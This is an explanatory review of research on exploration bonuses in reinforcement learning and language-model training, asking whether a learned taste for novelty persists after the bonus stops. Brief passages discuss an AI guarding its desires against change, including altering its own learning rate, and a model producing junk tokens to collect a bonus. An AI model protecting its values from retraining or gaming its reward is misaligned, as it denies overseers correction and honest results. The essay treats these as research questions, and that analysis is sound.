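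Byrnes would not want the drive left on, because an AI might put satisfying its curiosity ahead of people's welfare. In his example, an AI finds him in a burning house and hesitates to save him because it is curious about how people behave when they are on fire. An AI without the drive could still consider every way to rescue him. Curiosity can also get in the way of learning. Byrnes describes reading a very boring book because it would help with something he wanted to do, though he was more curious about almost anything else.

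His plan depends on the taste for novelty ending when the drive does. Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but that the agent doesn't necessarily come to want reward. An agent rewarded for novelty might therefore learn only to open doors and pick up keys, which supports the skeptic. But Turner's account also supports the critic, because habits that the bonus strengthened don't depend on the agent expecting another bonus. An agent that had come to want new rooms would still want them after the bonuses stopped, whereas one that wanted the bonus itself would have no reason to seek novelty once it knew they had stopped.

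Turner discussed this question in connection with a story about an agent rewarded for human approval. The agent first learns to be honest, then avoids trying deception so that a reward for deceiving people can't change its motives. The story's author doubted this would happen, because training in a complicated environment should also strengthen a general habit of trying new things in case they are good. Turner replied that bad experiences would probably narrow the habit to things that don't threaten the agent's existing values. Turner is curious about mathematics, for instance, but not about a life of crime. On either view, an agent could acquire a habit of exploring without receiving an exploration bonus.

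### C-BET

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021), the exploration an agent learned from a bonus continued after the bonus was removed. In their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), the agent first explores with a bonus and no task, then learns tasks in new environments with no bonus.

The bonus in the first phase is

1 / (N(new state) + N(change))

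where the second count is how often the agent has caused that particular change in its surroundings. Suppose the agent enters a state for the hundredth time. If it got there by walking, a change it has caused 10,000 times, it earns about 0.0001. If it got there by picking up a key, which it has done five times, it earns about 0.0095.

Both counts grow, so the bonus would eventually vanish. Parisi and colleagues don't consider this a problem when the agent also has a task reward. Without one, all rewards would fall to zero and every policy would be equally good, so training could no longer teach the agent to explore. They therefore reset each count at random, with a probability of 0.001 per step. If an agent spends one step in a hundred in some state, the count for that state averages about ten, however long training lasts.

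A small example shows why the counts are reset at random rather than at the start of every episode. An agent starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can move to C and back, while D is a dead end. If every episode begins with empty counts, B and C always seem new, and moving between them earns more than staying in D, so the agent never visits D. With random resets, the agent may start an episode with high counts for B and C, which makes D more attractive.

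After 50 million steps in three MiniGrid environments, Parisi and colleagues froze the exploration policy, which gives each action a score fᵢ. For each new task, they trained another set of scores, fₑ, on the task reward alone. The agent chose each action with a probability proportional to

exp(fᵢ + fₑ)

Suppose the agent can only pick up a key or walk on, and fᵢ is 2 higher for the key. If fₑ is equal for both, the agent picks up the key 88% of the time. If task training then makes fₑ 5 higher for walking on, the agent walks on 95% of the time. Parisi and colleagues say the task scores slowly overtake the exploration scores in this way. Where exploration conflicts with the task, they suggest also multiplying fᵢ by a number that shrinks during training.

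Without any task training, the frozen C-BET policy reached the goal in 34% of episodes, compared with 28% for a policy pretrained on state counts alone. These figures are averages over ten environments and three choices of pretraining environments. After pretraining in three environments, C-BET agents learned most tasks faster than agents trained with the other methods, and C-BET solved a harder maze than any other method did.

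Agents pretrained with RND, RIDE or a prediction-error bonus usually did worse than agents trained from scratch with both rewards. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the models behind these bonuses learned MiniGrid's simple rules before the policies could learn to explore. This supports the skeptic, since a bonus that fades quickly may leave no useful habit of exploring.

The habit also carried over to realistic indoor scenes. After training for 2 million steps in one simulated apartment, C-BET agents explored seven unfamiliar scenes without further training. They visited more than twice as many places per episode as agents trained with any other bonus. Some of those other agents did worse than random movement.

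C-BET shows that learned exploration can continue after the curiosity reward stops, even in unfamiliar places. But fᵢ was frozen, so task training had no chance to erase it. Nor does the fact that fₑ overtakes fᵢ show that the agent's interest in novelty faded. The exploration scores are as strong at the end as at the start, and they still determine what the agent does wherever fₑ scores the actions equally. Parisi and colleagues warn that such an agent might approach dangerous objects because similar ones made it curious during pretraining.

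More recently, researchers have also tried to keep the bonus from fading too early. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) resets a curiosity reward for agents that use images and language. Without the resets, the agents learned fairly well at first but fell behind later.

### When the exploring network keeps learning

Training on a task can change an exploration policy unless designers freeze it. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) warns that signals from a new task may quickly overwrite the weights, making the agent forget the exploratory skills it learned without a task reward. One remedy it describes, Behavior Transfer, keeps the pretrained policy for exploration alongside the new task policy, much as C-BET does.

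*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) compared training the exploration policy further with using it to guide a new policy. In Housekeep, a simulation of tidying a house, both approaches worked when the agents had been pretrained with the paper's main method. In Crafter, a survival game, further training did poorly regardless of the reward used in pretraining. The paper hypothesizes that the rewards in the two phases differed too much in size and frequency. Lowering learning rates and freezing early layers helped somewhat, but the agents learned more slowly or ended with lower scores than agents trained from scratch.

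Those scores don't measure what happened to the agents' curiosity. An agent could score badly because it forgot how to explore, or because it kept exploring when it should have pursued the task.

An agent can also lose a habit that was never penalized. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes an agent that plays well in a distant part of a game but badly near the start. While fine-tuning improves its play near the start, the agent rarely reaches the distant part, and its skill there decays. A preference for novelty might also fade as a side effect of learning something else.

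The task score may not show the loss. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, trained agents on a task in which an early clue shows which action will be right later. The two possible clues were equally common at first, but later in training one of them appeared 98% of the time. The agents then relied less on the clue, while their reward in the common case stayed stable.

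Galozy measures this reliance by adding up the differences between an agent's action probabilities after one clue and after the other. With two actions, an agent that is right 95% of the time after either clue scores 1.8. An agent that ignores the clue scores 0, but it can still be right 98% of the time by always choosing the action that is usually correct.

Galozy also proves a condition under which training must weaken the reliance. Suppose training on the common case pushes the measure of reliance down with a force of at least k, and the rare case can push it up with a force of at most L. The measure then falls whenever the rare case makes up less than k/(k + L) of training. If L is four times k, that threshold is 20%. The theorem doesn't establish how often training meets this condition, and the experiments are small. They also concern the use of information rather than a liking for it,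 but they show why a stable task score is weak evidence of what the agent has kept.

Halfway through a run of a toy model, *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) removed the random external noise that drove exploration, and exploration fell to 1% of its earlier rate. Because the exploration came from this noise, the experiment doesn't test what an agent retains after being rewarded for exploring.

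### Why a taste might survive

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes offers an explanation of when further training would erase a taste. He considers a future AI with one learning process that improves its understanding of the world and another that adjusts its desires according to reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward, including any mistakes in it. Byrnes calls too much of this adjustment over-sculpting. In under-sculpting, the adjustment stops too early, and the AI keeps desires that may depend on the order of its experiences.

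With the bonus gone, adjustment should pull an agent's desires towards the task. Suppose an agent values entering an unfamiliar room at 1 because of past bonuses. Each time it enters one, it moves that value a tenth of the way towards the reward it now receives, which is 0:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

After ten unfamiliar rooms the value is 0.35, and after fifty it is 0.005. But if the agent spends a million steps in one familiar room, the value stays at 1 under this rule, because the agent never learns that new rooms no longer give a reward. Forgetting from training a shared network might still lower it.

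A skeptic can reasonably argue that an agent that likes novelty will seek out the experiences that correct that preference. The critic's best case is an agent that trains on a narrow task after the bonus ends and then enters a much more varied world.

Correction is also weak when seeking novelty barely reduces the agent's return. With γ = 0.99, a one-step detour on the way to a goal lowers the discounted value of the reward by 1%, and with γ = 0.9999 by only 0.01%. If detours sometimes lead to better rewards, task training will strengthen the habit of seeking novelty.

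A more capable AI might deliberately protect its desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted, and an AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants, or even alter its own learning rate. He considers this a strong default for AIs with long-term goals, though not inevitable. The game-playing agents in these experiments show no sign of protecting their desires, so we can't use their behaviour to test this part of the argument. Some reactions may also sustain themselves. A person who fears spiders can go on fearing them after thousands of harmless encounters, because the fear itself makes each encounter unpleasant. A taste for novelty might last in the same way if merely expecting something new were rewarding.

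### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies removed a bonus, trained the same weights on the task alone, and then measured how much reward the agent would give up for novelty. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared otherwise matched training runs with and without a bonus, but never removed the bonus from a run that had it. The experiment used a pretrained model to control a simulated robot arm. Yardımcı keeps the bonus on even after the robot has solved a task, because a faster solution may exist and a real robot's surroundings keep changing. Rescaling by moving averages keeps the bonus from fading, and Yardımcı sets β so that an episode's bonus averages a tenth of the reward for success.

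The robot trained on 90 tasks, 65 of which it had never solved in ten attempts each. During training, it succeeded on those 65 tasks in 3 of 1,156 episodes with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without it. Yardımcı also tested the robot on ten older tasks that were not part of this training. It succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes before training, and afterwards in 75 with the bonus and 66 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are tentative because there was only one training run of each kind, but the bonus did not visibly damage the robot's existing skills.

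A decisive experiment would need four groups of agents with the same network, task and amount of training. The task should be easy enough to learn without a bonus, so that all groups can reach similar scores.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never paid | Task reward | Task reward | Measures ordinary exploration |
| Formerly paid | Task reward and bonus | Task reward | Tests whether a taste survives |
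| Same experience, never paid | Task reward, learning from recordings of the formerly paid agents | Task reward | Separates the effect of payment from that of seeing more |
| Always paid | Task reward and bonus | Task reward and bonus | Checks that the test can detect novelty-seeking |

The researchers would then switch off learning and put each agent at a fork. One path leads straight to a known reward. The other passes through a side room and reduces that reward. The room sometimes holds a familiar object and sometimes a kind the agent has never seen. The agent has learned that side rooms never contain rewards, and the episode ends when it reaches the known reward, so exploring the room can't help with the task.

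The researchers could vary how much reward the agent gives up by taking the detour, and find the amount at which it takes the detour half the time. If that amount is 0.12 for a new object and 0.02 for a familiar one, novelty is worth 0.10 to the agent. Subtracting the second amount corrects for detours that come from clumsiness or a general habit of entering rooms.

They would repeat the test with copies of each agent at the start of the second phase and after 1 million, 10 million and 100 million steps. In one version of the second phase, the agent would regularly meet new objects that earn no reward, and in another it would meet only familiar objects. A skeptic should expect the agents that once received the bonus to become like those that never did in both versions. The critic's view would gain support if the agents that once received the bonus still gave up reward for novelty after 100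 million steps, especially if they did so even after many unrewarding encounters. If the agents that learned from recordings gave up just as much, the cause would be their experience and not the bonus.

A further test could help distinguish a habit from a goal. The researchers would block the usual way into the side room and leave open a longer route that the agent had never used. An agent that had only learned to turn left at forks would fail to get in. An agent that found the longer route, and took it only when the room held something new, would be acting much more like one that wants novelty.

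*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is a model for the statistics. Metoyer published the main tests in advance and used 20 training runs per group to compare rewards based on needs that are relieved by events such as picking up an object. One test added a button that relieved every need at once. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, even though the intrinsic reward could never total more than 0.64 in an episode. Those agents had the button throughout training, so the result doesn't show whether an agent trained without it would go looking for it.

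With 20 runs per group, the proposed experiment could detect a fairly small taste for novelty. If the amount of reward agents would give up for novelty varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.045 between two groups. Fifty million steps of MiniGrid pretraining took Parisi and colleagues about eight hours on one machine. At that speed, training 80 agents through a first phase of 50 million steps and both versions of the second phase would take about 3,200 machine-hours, or roughly a week on 20 machines.

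## Exploration bonuses in language-model training and open-ended agents

The agents in Atari and MiniGrid begin training with no knowledge, and many need a bonus to find their first reward. A language model has already learned from text, so it starts with many ways to attempt a task. Designers mostly add an exploration bonus to keep it from abandoning those approaches too early. The most capable agents of 2025 and 2026 are language models that use tools. Whether the skeptical view applies to them depends on how designers compute the bonuses and which effects of the bonuses last.

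### How training on checkable tasks narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning works well for language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. A checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0.
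3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

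Researchers measure variety with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO for 260 steps. Between steps 120 and 260, its average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but its average pass@k (with k between 8 and 256) fell from 65.8% to 61.6%.

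*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) concludes that the narrowing also spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. The paper compares a model in training with its original version, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The model in training solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had never solved, although those questions provide no task reward to learn from.

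### A count-based bonus with a cap

MERCI, the method in *Count Counts*, estimates how often the model has been in a similar situation before, using a second copy of the language model with a small extra network attached. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, MERCI draws 20 random numbers, each 1 or −1, and trains the extra network to predict them from the text so far. As with DRND's random targets, the best prediction is the average of past draws, and its square averages about 1/N after N visits.

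MERCI adds up these values over an answer, divides by the answer's length and takes the square root. Before adding them up, it applies three filters:

- It keeps only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in a maths answer, or 20% in a database query.
- It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
- It removes content that has nothing to do with the problem.

The last filter matters most. Zhang and colleagues designed it to remove repetition, needless code and rare characters that a model might produce just to collect the bonus. Without this filter, average accuracy was 38.9%, below the 40.5% that GRPO reached with no bonus.

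MERCI then subtracts the group's average bonus from each answer's bonus, divides by the group's standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. It multiplies the result by the bonus coefficient β and adds it to the advantage, capping the addition at half the advantage's absolute value. In the example above, the bonus can raise the positive advantage from 1.73 to at most 2.60 and the negative one from −0.58 to at most −0.29, so training still discourages the wrong answer. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the task advantage is zero, so the cap is also zero and the bonus has no effect.

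The estimate of 1/N shrinks with experience, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that decay, as rescaling by a short moving average does. So the fading has to come from β, which rises to its peak over the first ten steps and then falls towards a tenth of that peak at step 200. The main maths runs ended before then. By the schedule's formula, β was still at 44% of its peak when the GRPO run ended at step 120, and at 19% when a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, ended at step 160.

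MERCI raised average accuracy on the six maths tests from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. In a test on writing database queries, it restored only part of the lost variety. On a set of databases the model had not trained on, GRPO reduced pass@16 from the original model's 94.6% to 82.9%, and GRPO with MERCI reduced it to 85.6%.

### Paying only for success

A designer can also refuse to pay for novelty in a wrong answer. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, use this rule:

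bonus = 1 − similarity to the closest remembered solution, if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

A small language model converts each solution into a vector, and the similarity between two solutions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Hu and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages, with a fixed coefficient of 1. If all six answers in a group are correct, their task advantages are zero, and a solution with a similarity of 0.7 to its closest match gets an advantage of 0.3 from the bonus. The model therefore learns only from novelty on questions it has mastered.

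This bonus does not necessarily fade, because the memory holds only the six latest correct solutions to each problem. A model that rotated through twenty ways of solving a problem could keep earning the bonus. Hu and colleagues found that the novelty signal stayed active throughout their 250 training steps.

A second technique applies to problems on which every attempt fails. The model restarts from the partial solution it wrote with the least uncertainty. Together, the two techniques raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths tests from 47.1% to 52.0%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. Most of the improvement came from the novelty bonus, which alone raised the two scores by 4.0 and 4.2 points.

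Paying only for correct answers removes the most obvious conflict with the task, since the model can't earn a bonus by being wrong. The size of the bonus still matters. With the restarts kept in place, Hu and colleagues tried four coefficients:

| Coefficient | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

At 5, the model did worse than with no bonus, even though every bonus went to a correct answer.

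In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a model an exploration bonus for using a tool, whether or not it finds anything new. The 35-billion-parameter model proves exercises from advanced maths textbooks, and it can look at the table of contents, search the book and read sections. A wrong proof earns −1 and a correct one earns 1, plus β if the model successfully consulted the book at least once. β falls from 1 to 0.25 over the 50 training steps. Kong and colleagues kept it above zero so that the model would still have some incentive to consult the book late in training.

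They had a clear reason for adding the bonus. When they trained the model for correctness alone, it got much better at proofs and almost stopped opening the book:

| Training | Correct proofs | Attempts that used the book | Lookups per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 36.9% | 1.5 |
| Correctness only | 74.9% | 6.7% | 0.3 |
| Correctness and bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% | 5.9 |
| Correctness, bonus and ratings of each lookup | 79.5% | 58.4% | 3.0 |

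In the last row, a frozen copy of the original model rates each lookup, and training gives less credit to those rated harmful. The bonus requires only one lookup, but the model trained with the bonus but no ratings made about six per attempt. The model trained with ratings made half as many and proved more. So the bonus led the model to make more lookups than it required, and a second signal was needed to reduce them.

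### Novelty within a batch

The elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues starts afresh with every group of answers, so it doesn't fade with experience. In the training runs they summarised each answer with 32 or 128 numbers taken from the model's internal state, and used

reward = correctness + 0.01 × bonus

where the bonus lies between 0 and 1. The coefficient is constant. The model receives no bonus when every answer in the group is wrong, because Tuyls and colleagues found that paying it then hurt performance.

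An exploration bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 has a negligible effect when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, but a large one when every answer is correct. Suppose half of eight answers are correct, and two of the correct ones have bonuses of 0.6 and 0.4. Their advantages differ by only about 0.004, compared with a gap of about 2 between correct and wrong answers. If all eight are correct, four with a bonus of 0.6 and four with 0.4, the rewards are 1.006 and 1.004. The standard deviation is then 0.001, and standard GRPO gives the answers advantages of +1 and −1. These advantages would be the same with a coefficient of 1 or 0.0001.

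Dividing by the standard deviation would weaken annealing in the same way. If every proof in a group is correct and half of them used the textbook, standard GRPO gives the same advantages whether β is 1 or 0.25. Such a group has no wrong answers for the bonus to favor, but at any β above zero, the bonus fully determines which kind of correct answer the model learns to give. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding their bonus after the division.

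Tuyls and colleagues' bonus did preserve variety. On problems from AIME 2024, a US maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model in 256. Its pass@k matched or beat the original model's at large k, with small losses at low k.

They also used the same novelty measure without any training, to choose a varied set of answers from a large pool. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, while the strongest almost always benefited. This counts against the skeptical expectation that bonuses will become less useful as agents improve, although choosing among finished answers is easier than training on a bonus.

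Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, add a term to the training objective that favours lowering the probability of answers the previous version of the model would give. The gains were about 1% on three familiar reasoning tests and 1.5% on five unfamiliar ones.

### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues come closest to the classical theory. There are far too many possible chains of reasoning to count, but a maths question usually leads a model to only a few final answers. Even with a large number of attempts, they found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. So they count those:

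bonus = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. This is an upper-confidence-bound method, like the gambler's margin of error in interval estimation. They also prove that in a simplified model, the number of mistakes depends on the number of answers and not on the number of chains of reasoning. The proof assumes that learning from one chain carries over to others with the same answer.

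This bonus fades, but not quickly for every answer. Lowering it to 0.1 for each of 50 answers takes 5,000 attempts, or 625 rounds of eight attempts.

The plain version helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently help on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it makes the model repeat wrong answers. Repeating an action in a game with random outcomes gives the agent new information, but a model learns nothing new by repeating a wrong answer to a maths question, because the answer is wrong every time.

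The best version of the bonus subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that. The penalty approaches 0.5 for every answer, so it eventually no longer favors one answer over another. The bonus is switched off when all the answers in a batch are correct, because it would otherwise push the model away from answers it had mastered. This version improved results on new questions across both models and the datasets tested.

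Song and colleagues also tried penalizing repeated answers within a batch of eight. An answer that matches three of the other seven gets a penalty of 3/8. On unsolved questions, this raised the average number of distinct answers per batch from 4.8 to 5.4. The penalty ignores earlier batches, so a model could avoid it forever by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers every time. A bonus based on the full history has the opposite weakness, since a model could collect it by giving eight copies of whichever answer it has tried least.

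| Method | What reduces the bonus over training | Role of success |
|---|---|---|
| MERCI | A schedule, towards 10% of the peak | Wrong answers can earn it, but the cap keeps their advantage negative |
| ExTra | Nothing | Only correct answers earn it |
| Textbook bonus | A schedule, down to 25% of the starting value | Only correct proofs earn it |
| Elliptical bonus within a group | Nothing | At least one answer in the group must be correct |
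| Count of final answers | Repeating an answer to the same question | Right and wrong answers earn it alike |
| Penalty for repeats in a batch | Nothing, though varied answers avoid the penalty | Right and wrong answers incur it alike |

Only the bonus based on counts of final answers fades by itself in the way the classical proofs describe. The skeptic's claim that designers keep the bonus under control has better support, since most of these methods limit it with a cap, a schedule or a requirement of success.

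### Exploring without a bonus

A skeptic could even argue that language models don't need the bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve problems it couldn't solve at all before that training. It measures this with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use.

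The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Zhai and colleagues tested the agent on 100 of these questions before and after 1,000 steps of training that rewarded only correct answers. It had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. The original model solved 77 questions. The trained model solved 81, including five that the original never solved, but failed one that the original had solved.

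Another run added 0.1 to the reward when an attempt retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. The agent received this bonus whether or not its answer was correct. It solved 78 questions, gaining four and losing three.

The comparison is uneven because a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the run with the bonus at step 700. The run without the bonus had also reached only 78 questions by step 850 and gained its last three in the final 150 steps, so the difference in training time could explain the whole gap. The experiment does show that an agent can gain new abilities without a bonus. Zhai and colleagues suggest that their bonus had little to add because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per question.

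Designers can also make exploration pay through the task reward. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each task, stopping when it succeeded. After each failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong and read it before the next attempt. Their method, LaMer, gives earlier attempts credit for later success:

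credit = reward in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after

If the model fails twice and then earns a reward of 1, the first attempt receives a credit of 0.36 and the second receives 0.6. A failed attempt therefore earns credit if it leads to success. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary training method tested.

| Task | First attempt: ordinary | First attempt: LaMer | Within three attempts: ordinary | Within three attempts: LaMer |
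|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

LaMer's agents learned to explore with no reward for novelty, as Rentschler and Roberts's small model did with slot machines. The LaMer agents also did worse on the first attempt in two of the three tasks. That is a reasonable tradeoff if more attempts follow, but a user who allows only one attempt would get the worse result and no later benefit. So an agent can explore more than its situation calls for even if it never received an exploration bonus.

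### Agents at work

Once a model is released with fixed weights, it receives no reward, so it gets no exploration bonus however many new situations it meets. Past bonuses can affect its behaviour only through what training left in the weights.

In the textbook experiment, Kong and colleagues used the bonus only in training. When they tested the finished model, it still consulted the book in 58.4% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the model trained for correctness alone. The behaviour therefore continued without the bonus, at least while the weights stayed fixed. But this is weak evidence that the model looks things up for its own sake, because the book also helped it prove more of the exercises (79.5% with the book and 71.7% without it).

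Freezing the weights also rules out further training on the task, one of the skeptic's remedies. The model then keeps any unwanted habit for as long as people use it, so the designer has to find and correct such habits before release.

A designer can also make a language model seek novelty without changing its weights. Tuyls and colleagues did this by adding a novelty score, based on the model's earlier answers to the same question, to its preference for each possible next token. On 200 hard maths problems, this method solved fewer than ordinary sampling when the model had few attempts, but more once it had over about 500 to 640. Of the ways to encourage exploration in a language model, this is the easiest to remove, because the effect ends when the designer sets the score's coefficient to zero.

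Agents that keep learning while they work are a different case. Kong and colleagues describe several steps toward such agents, including OpenClaw-RL and SEAL. OpenClaw-RL updates an agent using feedback from what happens after its actions. SEAL trains a model to write material for its own further training, using the model's later performance as the learning signal. Either system could in principle also receive an exploration bonus.

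The open-world problem would then return in full, because the count of final answers starts at zero for every new question. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each question and gives four different answers twice each. Each answer earns a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.71 the second, for an average of 0.85. If users keep bringing new questions, the average stays at 0.85, even though the bonus fades on each question as designed. ExTra also keeps a separate memory for each problem. A schedule could still reduce either bonus, but only if the designer decides when a system that never finishes training should stop exploring.

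The success requirement would also be harder to keep. A checker can compare a maths answer with the known one, and Kong and colleagues gave their judge a reference proof for every exercise, but many tasks people give an agent have no answer key. Song and colleagues say their methods apply only to checkable problems with a manageable number of answers, and Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without a checker while keeping models from exploiting the reward.

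Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Tencent took part in these studies, so large companies are interested in such bonuses. The training experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they don't establish whether any company trains its most capable commercial models this way. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether the training reward included a bonus, how the company measured novelty, what the bonus's final coefficient was, and whether a final phase of training omitted the bonus.
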